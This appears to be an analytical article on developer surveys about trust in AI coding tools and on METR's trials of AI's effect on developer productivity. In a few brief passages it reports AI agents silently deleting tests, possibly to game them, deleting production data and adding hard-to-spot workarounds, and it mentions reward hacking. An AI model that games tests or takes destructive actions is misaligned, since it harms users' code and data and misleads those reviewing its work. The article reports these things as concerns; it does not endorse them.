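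The wider wording could raise reported trust even if nobody's opinion of AI code changed. Suppose 61% of respondents who have code in mind trust AI at least somewhat, as in 2024, and 85% of those who have proofreading or meeting notes in mind do. If three in eight respondents were thinking of proofreading or meeting notes in 2025, the total would be 70%. Three in eight is probably too many, because writing new code was the most common use of AI, reported by 71% of people whose jobs include it. A smaller share would still explain part of the rise.

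The spread of AI could also have raised the figures. In 2024, 75.9% of DORA's respondents relied on AI for at least one task at work, and in 2025, 90% used it. DORA labels its 2025 trust chart "respondents" and its reliance chart "AI users", which suggests that non-users also answered the trust question. However, DORA does not always keep the two groups separate. Its executive summary reports that 95% of respondents rely on AI, but a later chapter shows that this is 95% of AI users, or about 86% of respondents.

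Suppose non-users did answer in both years. The whole change could then come from there being fewer of them, if about 23.5% of users and 88.7% of non-users had little or no trust throughout:

2024: 0.759 × 23.5 + 0.241 × 88.7 = 39.2

2025: 0.90 × 23.5 + 0.10 × 88.7 = 30.0

The spread of AI probably explains only some of the nine-point change. For it to explain the whole change, non-users would have to be very wary of AI, and in 2024 many of them presumably ticked "NA" and dropped out of the figures. Together with the new wording, the spread of AI could account for most of the change.

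### How DORA estimates the effects of AI

DORA also tries to estimate what AI does to the people and teams that adopt it. Its method has three main steps.

DORA's analysis starts with survey answers. Respondents rate things such as how much they rely on AI, how good their code is, and how burned out they feel. They also estimate figures for their team's releases, such as the percentage of changes that cause a failure needing a fix.

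DORA then looks for questions that people answer in similar ways and combines them into a single score, called a factor. For example, people who rely heavily on AI to write code also tend to rely on it to explain code and write tests. The 2024 score for AI adoption combined overall reliance on AI with reliance for six tasks: writing code, summarising information, explaining code, optimising code, documentation and writing tests. A factor is steadier than any single answer because one careless answer affects it less.

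Finally, a statistical model compares respondents who have different adoption scores but are otherwise alike. In simplified form, the model is:

outcome = baseline + *b* × AI adoption + adjustments for personal traits, work environment and team processes

The number *b* is the estimated difference in the outcome associated with a given difference in adoption. DORA publishes it with an 89% interval, which has an 89% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

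In 2024, DORA reported its results as the change associated with a 25% increase in AI adoption. The 25% refers to an individual's adoption score, not the share of a company's staff who use AI. In 2025, DORA used standardised units instead, so only the direction of each result can be compared with 2024.

| Outcome | 2024 estimate, for 25% more AI adoption | 2025 direction, with more AI adoption |
|---|---|---|
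| Code quality | 3.4% higher | Higher |
| Organisational performance | 2.3% higher | Higher |
| Productivity (2025: individual effectiveness) | 2.1% higher | Higher |
| Team performance | 1.4% higher | Higher |
| Product performance | No clear difference | Higher |
| Time spent on valuable work | 2.6% lower | Higher |
| Delivery throughput | 1.5% lower | Higher |
| Delivery stability | 7.2% lower | Lower |

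Throughput is the speed of delivery, measured by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Stability is measured by how often a release creates more work, either because it causes a failure or because the team has to release an unplanned fix for a bug users have run into.

The 2024 stability result was the most striking because DORA also found that code quality rose with AI adoption, and better code should mean fewer failures. DORA hypothesizes that AI lets people write more code in the same time, so each change gets bigger, and bigger changes are slower to release and more likely to break something. It also suggests that reviewers may be getting faster partly by trusting AI-generated code "a bit too much".

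Kim's foreword to the 2025 report lists other problems he has had with AI, including silently deleted tests, broken functionality and deleted production data. An agent might delete a test to game it or by mistake. DORA's questions about AI don't cover how often any of this happens, so its stability estimate includes such cases without showing how many there are.

### Why the estimates are associations

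DORA sometimes writes as if AI caused these differences. One heading in the 2024 report is "AI is hurting delivery performance", and the 2025 summary describes AI adoption as improving throughput. A survey taken at one moment can't establish cause. For example, a team whose releases keep failing might fall behind schedule and use AI more to catch up. Its members would then report high AI adoption and poor stability, even though the poor stability came first.

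A third factor, such as haste, could also produce the pattern. A company racing to launch a product may cut testing short and push its staff to use AI. DORA adjusts for the traits and processes it measures, but haste is hard to measure. The same person also reports both the AI use and the results, so a cheerful respondent may rate everything a little higher. That could help explain why code quality and productivity rise with AI adoption, but it can't explain why stability falls.

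A further problem with the 2025 estimates is that DORA made trust part of the adoption score. The new score combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem to solve, and how much they trust the quality of its output. DORA explains that people answer the three questions in very similar ways and that trust and use probably reinforce each other.

Take two developers who rely on AI "a lot" and use it "most of the time", which is the second-highest answer on each scale. One trusts the output "a little" and the other "a great deal". With answers scored from one to five and averaged, the first developer's adoption is 3.3 and the second's is 4.3, although they use AI equally. (DORA's actual weights may differ.)

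This makes some of the positive results partly circular. A developer whose team releases good code quickly has reason to trust her tools, and her trust raises her adoption score. The model would then link higher adoption with faster delivery even if AI had not sped it up. DORA attributes the changes since 2024 in throughput, product performance and valuable work to people, teams and tools adapting to AI. They may well have adapted, but the change of measure would push the results in the same direction. DORA did not use the 2024 measure in 2025, so it isn't clear how much of the shift is real.

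The stability result is more reliable. Developers who see more failures should trust AI less, which would lower their adoption scores and weaken any link between adoption and failures, but DORA still found a link. DORA also tested whether failures matter less when AI helps a team fix them quickly, and found no evidence that they do. Unstable delivery was associated with worse products and more burnout regardless of the level of AI adoption.

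The effects are small, however. DORA's 2025 chart runs only from −0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. A difference of 0.20 is roughly the gap between a person in the middle of the sample and one who ranks above 58% of it.

### What goes with higher trust

DORA found in 2024 that frequent users of AI trust it more, and Stack Overflow found the same when it compared daily and weekly users. DORA describes a loop in which trust leads people to use AI and using it builds trust, but neither its surveys nor Stack Overflow's can show how strong each effect is.

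DORA's 2025 report also refers to five strategies from earlier research that companies could use to raise trust. The 2024 report recommends three things that bear on trust: a clear company policy on AI, time to practise with the tools, and good automated tests. For the generative AI report, DORA asked respondents whether their employers had clear policies on AI, gave them working hours to learn the tools, and had safeguards for security and privacy.

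An AI policy can make developers more comfortable by settling which tools they may use and what code they may paste into them. That is a good reason to have one, but it has little to do with whether the tools' output is correct. Trust may also come before the policy, because companies where developers already like AI may be more likely to write one.

Practice is more likely to improve judgement as well as confidence, because a developer who tries an assistant on low-risk work can learn which jobs it does badly. Her overall trust rating on a survey could rise or fall as a result.

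Fast feedback could affect trust in another way. One developer whom DORA interviewed in 2024 said his company did not worry about people pasting in AI-generated code, because it had "so many layers to check it". A developer in that position can trust AI output more, since a reviewer or an automated test will probably catch a bad mistake. DORA's trust figure could therefore rise because companies check AI-generated code better, even if the code is no more reliable. Automated tests can catch such mistakes only if the code has to work to pass them.

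Some developers trust AI too little. The 2025 report includes a small study in which graduate researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tracked the eye movements of student developers working with an AI assistant. The students spent nearly 19% of their visual attention on the AI chat during mechanical tasks, such as installing a package, but less than 1% when they had to make sense of a cryptic function. While working on that function, they often ignored accurate suggestions that would have saved time. More trust would have helped them there, though it might have hurt them with a different function.

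### Why DORA and Stack Overflow disagree

Articles about the surveys often present them as agreeing. Briefly's *DORA Report Finds AI Is an Amplifier in Software Development* uses Stack Overflow's 2025 figures on trust and distrust to support the concerns in DORA's report, although DORA's figures had improved since 2024. DORA cites the Stack Overflow survey for its numbers on AI use, but DORA's section on trust leaves out Stack Overflow's trust result.

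Many differences between the surveys could explain why one finds more trust than the other in a given year, but far fewer could explain why trust rose in one and fell in the other, because that requires something to change between 2024 and 2025.

The share of respondents who don't use AI rose from about zero to at least a fifth in Stack Overflow's trust figures. In DORA's, it fell from about 24% to 10%, if everyone was asked the trust question. Since non-users are likely to trust AI less, these shifts would lower Stack Overflow's trust figure and raise DORA's even if no developer's opinion changed.

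Among Stack Overflow respondents who use AI, trust fell by between one and seven points. DORA's nine-point rise also shrinks once part of it is attributed to the question's new wording and the spread of AI. The two surveys are then compatible with only a small change in trust among people who use AI at work, which would leave much less of a decline for reward hacking, or any other proposed cause, to explain.

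The difference between accuracy and quality is a weaker explanation for the opposite trends, because quality would have had to improve while accuracy got worse, and it is hard to see why that would happen.

The difference between the answer scales doesn't explain the trends either, but it makes the levels nearly impossible to compare. DORA's "somewhat", the most common answer in 2025 at 46%, has no clear equivalent on Stack Overflow's scale. The share of DORA's respondents who trusted AI output was 70% if "somewhat" counts as trust and 24% if it doesn't, compared with 33% for Stack Overflow.

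Who is in each sample may matter more. DORA's respondents answer about their jobs, where an employer may have paid for good tools and set up code review. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site, so its trust figure would fall if satisfied AI users stopped visiting. DORA's sample may also have shifted, since it grew by about two-thirds in a year. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (Kim and Harvey, 2025) names GitHub and GitLab among the companies that worked with DORA on the 2025 research. Both sell AI coding tools, and if they helped find respondents, their customers may have been more common in the sample.

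Differences in timing and exposure to agents probably matter little. DORA's 2025 survey ran from 13 June to 21 July, overlapping with the last days of Stack Overflow's, so both groups had used much the same generation of tools. About 17% of DORA's respondents used AI in "agent mode" at least once a day, close to the 14% of Stack Overflow's who used agents daily. Another 61% of DORA's respondents never used agent mode.

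Google's commercial interest doesn't seem to have dictated the results. DORA published the 2024 finding that delivery got worse with AI adoption, which doesn't help a company sell AI tools to software teams. The interest is easier to see in how Google describes the numbers. Salva, writing on Google's blog, calls the 2025 results "a trust and productivity paradox", and DORA calls developers' scepticism healthy and a sign of mature adoption. The same answers show that 76% of respondents trusted AI output no more than "somewhat".

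## Complaints about "almost right" code, and the JetBrains and GitHub surveys

A low trust rating does not show what went wrong with the code. In 2025 Stack Overflow also asked respondents to choose, from a list, the problems they had met with AI tools. Two-thirds chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and the company's blog gave this complaint as a cause of the fall in trust. But Stack Overflow had never asked the question before, so the result can't explain a change from the previous year, and the percentage is harder to interpret than it looks. JetBrains, GitHub and Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, have asked about the quality of AI code in other ways. Their results range from warm approval to almost universal doubt, largely because they asked the question differently.

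### The list of frustrations

Stack Overflow asked, "When using AI tools, which of the following problems or frustrations have you encountered?" The question drew 31,476 respondents, who could choose more than one option.

| Answer | Ticked by (%) | Highest possible share of regular users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite | 66 | 86 |
| Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming | 45.2 | 59 |
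| I don't use AI tools regularly | 23.5 | – |
| I've become less confident in my own problem-solving | 20 | 26 |
| It's hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3 | 21 |
| Other (write in) | 11.6 | 15 |
| I haven't encountered any problems | 4 | 5 |

The last column allows for the 23.5% who said they did not use AI tools regularly. If none of them ticked "almost right", all 66 points came from the other 76.5% of respondents:

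66 ÷ 76.5 = 86%

If all of them ticked it, the share among regular users was much lower:

(66 − 23.5) ÷ 76.5 = 56%

The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because people who seldom use the tools have had fewer chances to be annoyed by them. It is unlikely to be at the very top, though. About 21,800 people told Stack Overflow that year that they used AI tools at least weekly, and about 20,800 people chose "almost right", so 95% of weekly and daily users would have had to choose it to account for all those responses. Some of the responses presumably came from people who used AI once a month, or who had tried an assistant, disliked it and given it up.

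Even an exact share among regular users would not be an error rate. The question has no time limit and says nothing about how often the problem occurs, so a developer who met one near miss in 2023 and a developer who meets three before lunch give the same answer. Suppose a tool produces code that is subtly wrong only once in every hundred suggestions. After a hundred suggestions, the chance that its user has met at least one such case is

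1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

and after five hundred it is over 99%. A tool that fails one time in five would get its user to the same point within a few days. So the share of developers who have met the problem could go up while the tools improve, simply because people use them more.

By the same arithmetic, nearly every regular user must have encountered some almost-right code, yet at least 14% of them did not select that option. Respondents seem to have selected only the problems that bothered them. The 66% is therefore best read as the share of respondents who found near misses common or irritating enough to report when prompted by a list.

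The list also had no option for code that is plainly wrong, calls functions that don't exist, or has a security hole. A developer whose assistant kept inventing functions could tick "almost right" or write in an answer. About 3,650 people wrote one in, which is a lot for a question with ready-made answers, but Stack Overflow's results give only the number of write-ins. The two most popular items also overlap, since almost-right code takes a long time to debug.

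Stack Overflow had asked about the shortcomings of AI tools before. *Where developers feel AI coding tools are working* (2024) discusses how developers felt about the tools and how far they trusted the output. Stack Overflow's July 2025 blog post lists "top frustrations with AI" among that year's new questions. It introduces the frustrations with the words "The cause for this shift", meaning the falls in trust and favourability. That would be right only if developers met more almost-right code in 2025 than in 2024, or minded it more, and there is no 2024 figure to show either.

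There may be no later figure either. The 2026 questionnaire could have repeated the item, but ITmedia's summary of that year's AI results gives no "almost right" percentage and instead reports the conditions under which developers trust AI.

### Two exchanged figures

Many readers will have seen the wrong figure for the "almost right" complaint. Stack Overflow's blog post said that 45% of developers complained of "almost right" code, calling it the number-one frustration, and that 66% were spending more time fixing such code. The survey results reverse these figures, with 66% for "almost right" and 45.2% for debugging. The post is also inconsistent on its own terms, because a complaint made by 45% of developers cannot be number one when 66% make another.

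The exchange also changed the meaning of the second item. The questionnaire had one item about almost-right code and another about debugging AI-generated code in general, and the post combined them into a claim about the time people spent fixing almost-right code.

The company's press release of the same day correctly attributes the 45% to debugging but misreports another figure. It states that 75.3% of users said they don't trust AI answers. The question asked people to imagine a future in which AI can do most coding tasks, and to tick the situations in which they would still want another person's help, one of which was "When I don't trust AI's answers". A developer who trusts AI nearly all the time could tick that option, since she would still want a colleague's help on the rare day when an answer looked wrong. The blog post reports this figure accurately.

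TechSpot and another article, *Developer survey shows trust in AI coding tools is falling*, copied the blog post's error, reporting that 45% of developers named almost-correct solutions as their biggest frustration. VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025) gives both figures the right way round. ADTmag does too, but it took its trust figures (29%, down from 40%) from the blog post, so its article combines numbers from two versions of the same results.

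The mistake makes it look as if most developers complained about lost time and only a minority about "almost right" code. That is more misleading for a manager who wants to know whether AI tools save time than for one who wants to know whether to keep reviewing the code.

### JetBrains, 2023 to 2026

JetBrains has asked developers about AI every year since 2023, but its questions about quality have varied, so its results can't show whether trust has risen or fallen.

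*The State of Developer Ecosystem 2023* (JetBrains, 2023) surveyed 26,348 developers and included questions about AI for the first time. One question asked how likely they would be to delegate various jobs to an AI assistant if it performed as well as a person. Because the question assumes the assistant does the job well, it doesn't measure trust. Developers who said they would delegate their tests didn't enjoy writing them or saw no harm in a machine doing it, but they weren't rating the assistants available in 2023, which developers mostly used to ask general questions about software.

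The 2024 survey appears in this area mainly through JetBrains' *The State of Developer Experience and Developer Productivity*, which combines the 2024 and 2025 surveys. The report is chiefly about how companies measure developers' work, but it includes a section on AI's role in productivity. Each question drew between 146 and 6,144 responses. In a random sample, a percentage based on 6,144 responses would be accurate to within a little over one percentage point, and one based on 146 responses to within about eight.

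JetBrains collected 24,534 usable responses between April and June 2025. It used 34 criteria to exclude suspicious responses, such as questionnaires completed too quickly, and kept incomplete ones only if the person had answered the question about programming languages. JetBrains warns in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) that some bias may remain after weighting, because users of its products could have been more likely to respond. JetBrains offers an AI assistant inside its editors, so those users may have had more practice with AI than other developers, or at least with JetBrains' own assistant.

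When JetBrains asked about concerns that year, the five that came out on top were:

1. the inconsistent quality of AI-generated code
2. the tools' limited understanding of complex code and logic
3. privacy and security risks
4. possible harm to the developer's own skills
5. the tools' lack of context awareness

Inconsistent quality is a different problem from low quality. Developers can learn not to use a tool for database changes if it always fails at them, but if it gets the same sort of change right one day and wrong the next, they have to check everything. Developers who worry about inconsistency are in effect reporting that they find it hard to know how much to trust the tool. The second and fifth concerns describe ordinary reasons why a model makes mistakes, and none of the five is about tests.

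The concerns also differ from Stack Overflow's frustrations because people can be concerned about problems they have never experienced. For example, a developer who has read about leaked source code may worry about privacy even if her own code has never leaked.

In JetBrains' 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least once a week and 68% used them daily (@IT, 2026). In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only 23% of respondents used agents at work weekly or more often. The samples differ, and the definitions may too, but a gap that large must mostly reflect a change in how developers work. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) covers the same professionals' answers about how much of their code agents write.

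The full 2026 results cover 28,945 developers, and ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, gives a summary that includes both benefits and costs.

| Reported effect of AI, JetBrains 2026 | % |
|---|---|
| Faster coding and development | 76 |
| Faster completion of repetitive tasks | 74 |
| Higher productivity overall | 73 |
| Faster learning of new technologies, frameworks or languages | 59 |
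| Less mental effort | 48 |
| More time spent reviewing AI-generated code or other output | 58 |
| More time spent correcting or rewriting it | 42 |
| Difficulty getting the tools to produce the expected result | 38 |

The top five figures are for developers who use AI regularly. The three drawbacks are for "developers", who are probably the same people, since 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. In that case, at least 31% reported both higher productivity and more time spent on review, because 73% and 58% add up to 131%. Both can happen at once, since a developer who used to write one change a day and review one from a colleague may now review four from an agent, which takes her longer but lets her finish more.

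Review time is thus a poor measure of bad code. The share of developers who spend more time correcting or rewriting AI output, 42%, is a better measure, and it happens to be close to the 45.2% who complained to Stack Overflow about debugging a year earlier. Since 58% spend more time reviewing, at least 16% review more without spending more time correcting. Some of them may be reading code that turns out to be fine, while others may find mistakes and ask the agent to fix them, which they might not think of as correcting.

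JetBrains comes closest to a quality rating when it asks developers to compare AI solutions with their own. Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60% considered AI-generated solutions slightly or significantly better than what they would write themselves, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more.

The gap does not have to mean that experienced developers are more suspicious, because they are comparing AI code with their own, which is better. If an agent writes the same mediocre function for a new graduate and a fifty-year-old engineer, it will be better than the graduate's attempt and worse than the engineer's, so the two will rate it differently and both be right. Surprisingly, close to half of the most experienced group still said a machine's solutions were better than theirs.

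This result is compatible with a low score on Stack Overflow's trust question. Suppose an engineer gives an agent ten jobs. In six, its solution is neater than hers would have been, in three it is about as good, and in one it quietly drops the last day of each month from a payroll report. She could tell JetBrains that the agent's solutions are slightly better than her own, since that question is about typical quality, and still tell Stack Overflow that she somewhat distrusts them, since trust depends heavily on the worst case.

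According to ITHome, 55% of the 2026 respondents thought AI had made them more creative, and 46% felt less ownership of their code.

### GitHub's enterprise surveys

GitHub's surveys have the narrowest samples of the four programmes and the most favourable results. In 2023 GitHub surveyed 500 American developers at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 92% had used AI coding tools, at work or in their own time, and 70% expected the tools to give them an advantage at work, for example through better code or quicker completion. The 2024 survey added developers in Brazil, India and Germany. More than 97% of respondents had used the tools, and they generally reported that AI had improved the quality of their code.

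Only the American answers could show a trend from 2023 to 2024, and reported use had little room left to rise. The benefits developers expected in 2023 also differ from the improvement they perceived in 2024, since a developer in her first month with an assistant can expect better code without having seen any.

Perceived improvement has its own weakness because developers never see the code they would have written without the tool. They compare the result with their memory of past work or their estimate of how long the job should have taken. They may be right, but a survey of impressions can't show whether they are.

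Neither GitHub's published findings nor JetBrains' headline results include a rating of trust, so anyone who cites the four survey programmes together as evidence about trust is relying on Stack Overflow and DORA.

### Sonar's 96%

Sonar, a company whose business is checking code, surveyed over 1,100 developers in October 2025. According to its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 96% did not fully trust that AI-generated code was functionally correct, but only 48% always checked AI-assisted code before committing it to a project's history.

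Because of the word "fully", the first figure groups a developer who thinks AI code is right 98 times in 100 with one who thinks it is rubbish. The equivalent group on Stack Overflow's scale is everyone who did not choose "highly trust", and on DORA's it is everyone who did not choose "a great deal".

| Survey | Top answer | Chose it (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow 2023 | Highly trust | 3 | 97 |
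| Stack Overflow 2024 | Highly trust | 2.7 | 97.3 |
| Stack Overflow 2025 | Highly trust | 3.1 | 96.9 |
| DORA 2025 | A great deal | 4 | 96 |
| Sonar, October 2025 | Fully trust | 4 | 96 |

Counted this way, trust has hardly changed since 2023, even in the surveys where it supposedly collapsed. Very few programmers fully trust any code, including their own, and Sonar did not publish a comparable figure for code that people wrote. @IT's February 2026 report on Sonar's survey kept "fully" in its text but dropped it from its list of findings, which gave the result as 96% of developers not trusting AI-generated code to be functionally correct.

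The 48% is the more useful number because it is about behaviour. Combined with the 96%, it means that at least 44% of respondents lacked full trust and always checked, while at least 48% lacked full trust and sometimes committed code unchecked. Skipping the check can be sensible when little is at risk, as with a script that renames a developer's holiday photographs. But Sonar's respondents also used AI for more serious work. @IT reports that 88% used it for prototypes, 73% for applications that customers use and 58% for services critical to the business. The published figures don't show whether the unchecked code was mostly in the prototypes.

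Two other answers come closer to Stack Overflow's "almost right". In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. The 61% is a stronger complaint than Stack Overflow's 66% because Sonar's statement included the word "often", while a single bad experience was enough to count toward Stack Overflow's figure. All of Sonar's respondents had used AI at work in the past year, so non-users didn't affect the 61%.

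Sonar has a commercial interest in finding that developers distrust AI code and often fail to check it, because it sells automated code checking, which its announcement recommends. It recruited some respondents through its own user forum, where people who care about code quality gather. Sonar also reports that users of its SonarQube product were 44% less likely than others to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code. The product may explain some of the difference, but a company that pays for a code checker probably also has better tests and more patient reviewers.

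Sonar's survey also does not independently confirm the earlier ones. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* says the company designed the study to build on other leading developer surveys and answer questions they had left open. By October 2025, the best-known finding of those surveys was that developers used AI more and trusted it less. Sonar based its questions on that finding, so the answers could not easily have contradicted it.

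### Sponsors and question forms

Who paid for the surveys probably doesn't explain the whole range of results. GitHub sells an assistant and found better code, while Sonar sells code checking and found doubt, but Stack Overflow got answers almost as far apart within a single questionnaire, depending on how it asked.

| Form of question, Stack Overflow 2025 | Answer | Share (%) | People answering |
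|---|---|---|---|
| Scale from trust to distrust | Distrust the accuracy of AI output | 45.7 | 33,244 |
| List of frustrations | Have met "almost right" solutions | 66 | 31,476 |
| Statements about worries | Concerned about the accuracy of agents' information | 86.9 | 28,930 |
| Statements about benefits | Agents have reduced time spent on specific tasks | 70.1 | 12,823 |

The 87% of respondents who were concerned about accuracy is nearly twice the share who said they distrusted it, though both questions seem to be about the same thing. The gap comes from the answers each question allowed. On the trust scale, doubtful respondents had to weigh their doubts against the tool's successes and choose trust, distrust or a neutral answer. In the list of statements, they only had to agree that they were concerned, and most careful people are concerned about the accuracy of anything they rely on. People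 also tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias.

A list of frustrations has a similar effect, because it reminds people of irritations they had forgotten and ticking one more takes no effort. The only positive option was to report no problems, which 4% chose. If Stack Overflow had asked which benefits people had encountered, "saves me time on boring code" would surely have been chosen as often as "almost right" was. The survey's statements about the benefits of agents have the opposite effect. Each described an improvement, so respondents whose code had got worse could only disagree that it had got better, as would those who had noticed no change.

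The two sets of statements also went to different groups. About 9,850 people said they used agents at work. The question about worries went to almost three times as many, so at least two-thirds of the answers about agents' accuracy came from people who did not use them. The benefits question had 12,823 answers and probably included people who used AI only for autocompletion. If every agent user answered it, other people gave about 23% of the answers.

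Sponsors still influence what the surveys report, because they decide which lists of answers go into the questionnaire and which numbers go into the announcement. GitHub published on the improvements that an AI assistant brings to a company. Stack Overflow reported the frustrations, then described an emerging role for itself as a source of human-verified answers. JetBrains gives the most balanced account of the vendors, mostly because it asked about both benefits and drawbacks. In the same set of results, 73% reported higher productivity and 58% reported extra review.

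### What Go and Solidity developers reported

Teams behind programming languages have less to gain from particular survey results. Google created Go, and its Go team surveys users to decide what to work on next. Google also sells AI tools, so the survey is not wholly independent, but the team is mainly interested in people's experience of using Go.

The team collected 7,070 responses between 9 and 30 September 2025 and kept 5,379 after removing bots and junk. It recruited respondents through the Go blog, social media, and random invitations shown to people writing Go in two popular code editors, which reach developers who wouldn't have looked for a survey. *Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey* (Kulesza, 2026) reports that 53% used AI tools daily, while 29% had used them only a few times or not at all in the past month.

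Of those who gave an opinion, 55% were satisfied with their AI tools, with only 13% very satisfied and 42% somewhat satisfied. For Go itself, 91% were satisfied and 62% very satisfied. That comparison gives a reference point for the AI figure, but it favors Go because people who dislike a language tend to stop using it and never see its survey. Satisfaction is a different measure from trust, so this result does not contradict the 45.7% of Stack Overflow's respondents who expressed distrust.

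The team asked each person to describe, in their own words and without a list of options, something good they had accomplished with AI tools and something that had not worked out well. Everyone therefore had the same opportunity to praise and to complain. A team member then read all the answers and sorted them into categories. Because the question asked for a failure, the percentages show which problems people named, not how many people had problems.

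In the Go team's survey, 53% said their main problem was that the tools produced code that did not work, and another 30% complained that even working code was of poor quality. "Almost right" is a milder description than "did not work", possibly because Stack Overflow's list had no option for code that was simply broken. The Go team may also have grouped near misses with complete failures, since a program with one wrong line doesn't work either. Without common wording, the two surveys can't establish how often AI code fails narrowly and how often it fails badly. The distinction matters because nearly right code may be harder to notice than broken code.

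Solidity is a language for programs that run on blockchains, where a mistake can lose money that nobody can get back. Solidity (2026) had 1,095 respondents from 87 countries, of whom 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output. The second number is almost the same as Stack Overflow's 45.7%, but non-users can't account for much of it. If both percentages cover everybody, and if all of the 12% who used AI less than monthly were distrustful, then at least 33 of the 45 points came from monthly users:

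33 ÷ 88 = 37.5%

So at least three in eight of these regular users distrusted AI output. That is close to the rough estimate of 36% for Stack Overflow's users, though Solidity developers have unusually good reasons for caution and the sample of 1,095 volunteers is small. The result suggests that distrust is substantial among people who use AI tools, however it changed between 2024 and 2025.

Free-text answers can also reveal problems that no survey designer thought to list. Kulesza quotes a Go developer, whose employer has a large existing codebase, who wrote that the AI added "subtle behaviour paths" and that when it lacked a method it needed, it found a way around or relied on a side effect. The developer said these problems were sometimes hard to spot in review, and that checking for them was tiring enough to cancel out the gain in speed. This is a single comment, and a clumsy workaround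 is not necessarily an attempt to get past a check.

The Go developers' favourite uses for AI were writing unit tests (tests of one small piece of a program), repetitive code and documentation, autocompletion, and tidying up working code. The team thinks developers see quality as less critical in these tasks and so let the AI take the first pass. If a developer lets AI draft the tests and then has an agent write the program, AI is producing both the code and the check on it.

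## How survey answers compare with recorded work

Survey answers record developers' impressions, such as the Go developer's report that checking AI code cancelled out the time it saved. Researchers have tested such impressions by timing developers at work, asking the maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written changes, and following changes through company records. The results suggest that developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. The evidence on how well they judge whether its code is correct is less direct.

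### A timed trial in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

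Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job. When they allowed it, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers recorded their screens and noted how long they spent on each job, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review.

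Because the developers described the jobs before the random assignment, AI couldn't change which jobs counted. Many other studies count lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. Becker and colleagues instead measured the change in time per job:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

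The jobs that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for the developers' forecasts of difficulty. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%, and the adjusted estimate was 19%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
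| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured in the trial | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the lower end is well above every forecast.

The measured times came from the developers' own notes, so they had evidence of a slowdown when they estimated a speed-up. Their forecasts for individual jobs were fairly good, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time, whether or not the job allowed AI. They could tell which jobs would take longer, but they misjudged how their work with AI compared with doing the same jobs without it. GitHub's respondents faced the same difficulty when they rated whether AI had improved their code.

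Cursor's usage data show that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes it generated. They rejected the rest, then tried another request or wrote the code themselves. This figure excludes three developers who used their own subscriptions. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% said they read every line. In the screen recordings of work where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, equivalent to about eleven minutes of a two-hour job.

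These developers believed that AI made them faster, even though they rejected more than half of the code it wrote. A developer like this could tell one survey that AI raises her productivity and another that she distrusts its accuracy, and perhaps only the first answer would be wrong. The rejection rate isn't an error rate, because developers may also reject correct code that they find clumsy.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown, including the size of the projects, the low reliability of the AI's output and the developers' familiarity with the code. The developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, where AI could add less. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant, in a post called *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, also expected people to misread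 the result. But he found a slowdown on the selected tasks quite plausible, and wrote that he was now less confident in his own sense of being faster.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original participants and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that when developers could use AI, the returning ones took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), with both intervals including zero.

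The larger problem is that some developers and jobs were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the jobs where AI was forbidden.

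If developers hold back the jobs that AI would speed up most, a trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the others. Her true saving is 25%. If she withholds three of the five jobs that AI would halve, the trial includes only seven jobs. Those take 600 minutes with AI and 700 without, so the measured saving is 14%.

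METR therefore thinks developers gain more from AI than its estimates suggest, and more than they did in early 2025, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more. It also doubts the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once, because they often did other work while an agent was running.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task, so nobody could hold tasks back. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so this 1.8-times speed-up compares one model with the other.

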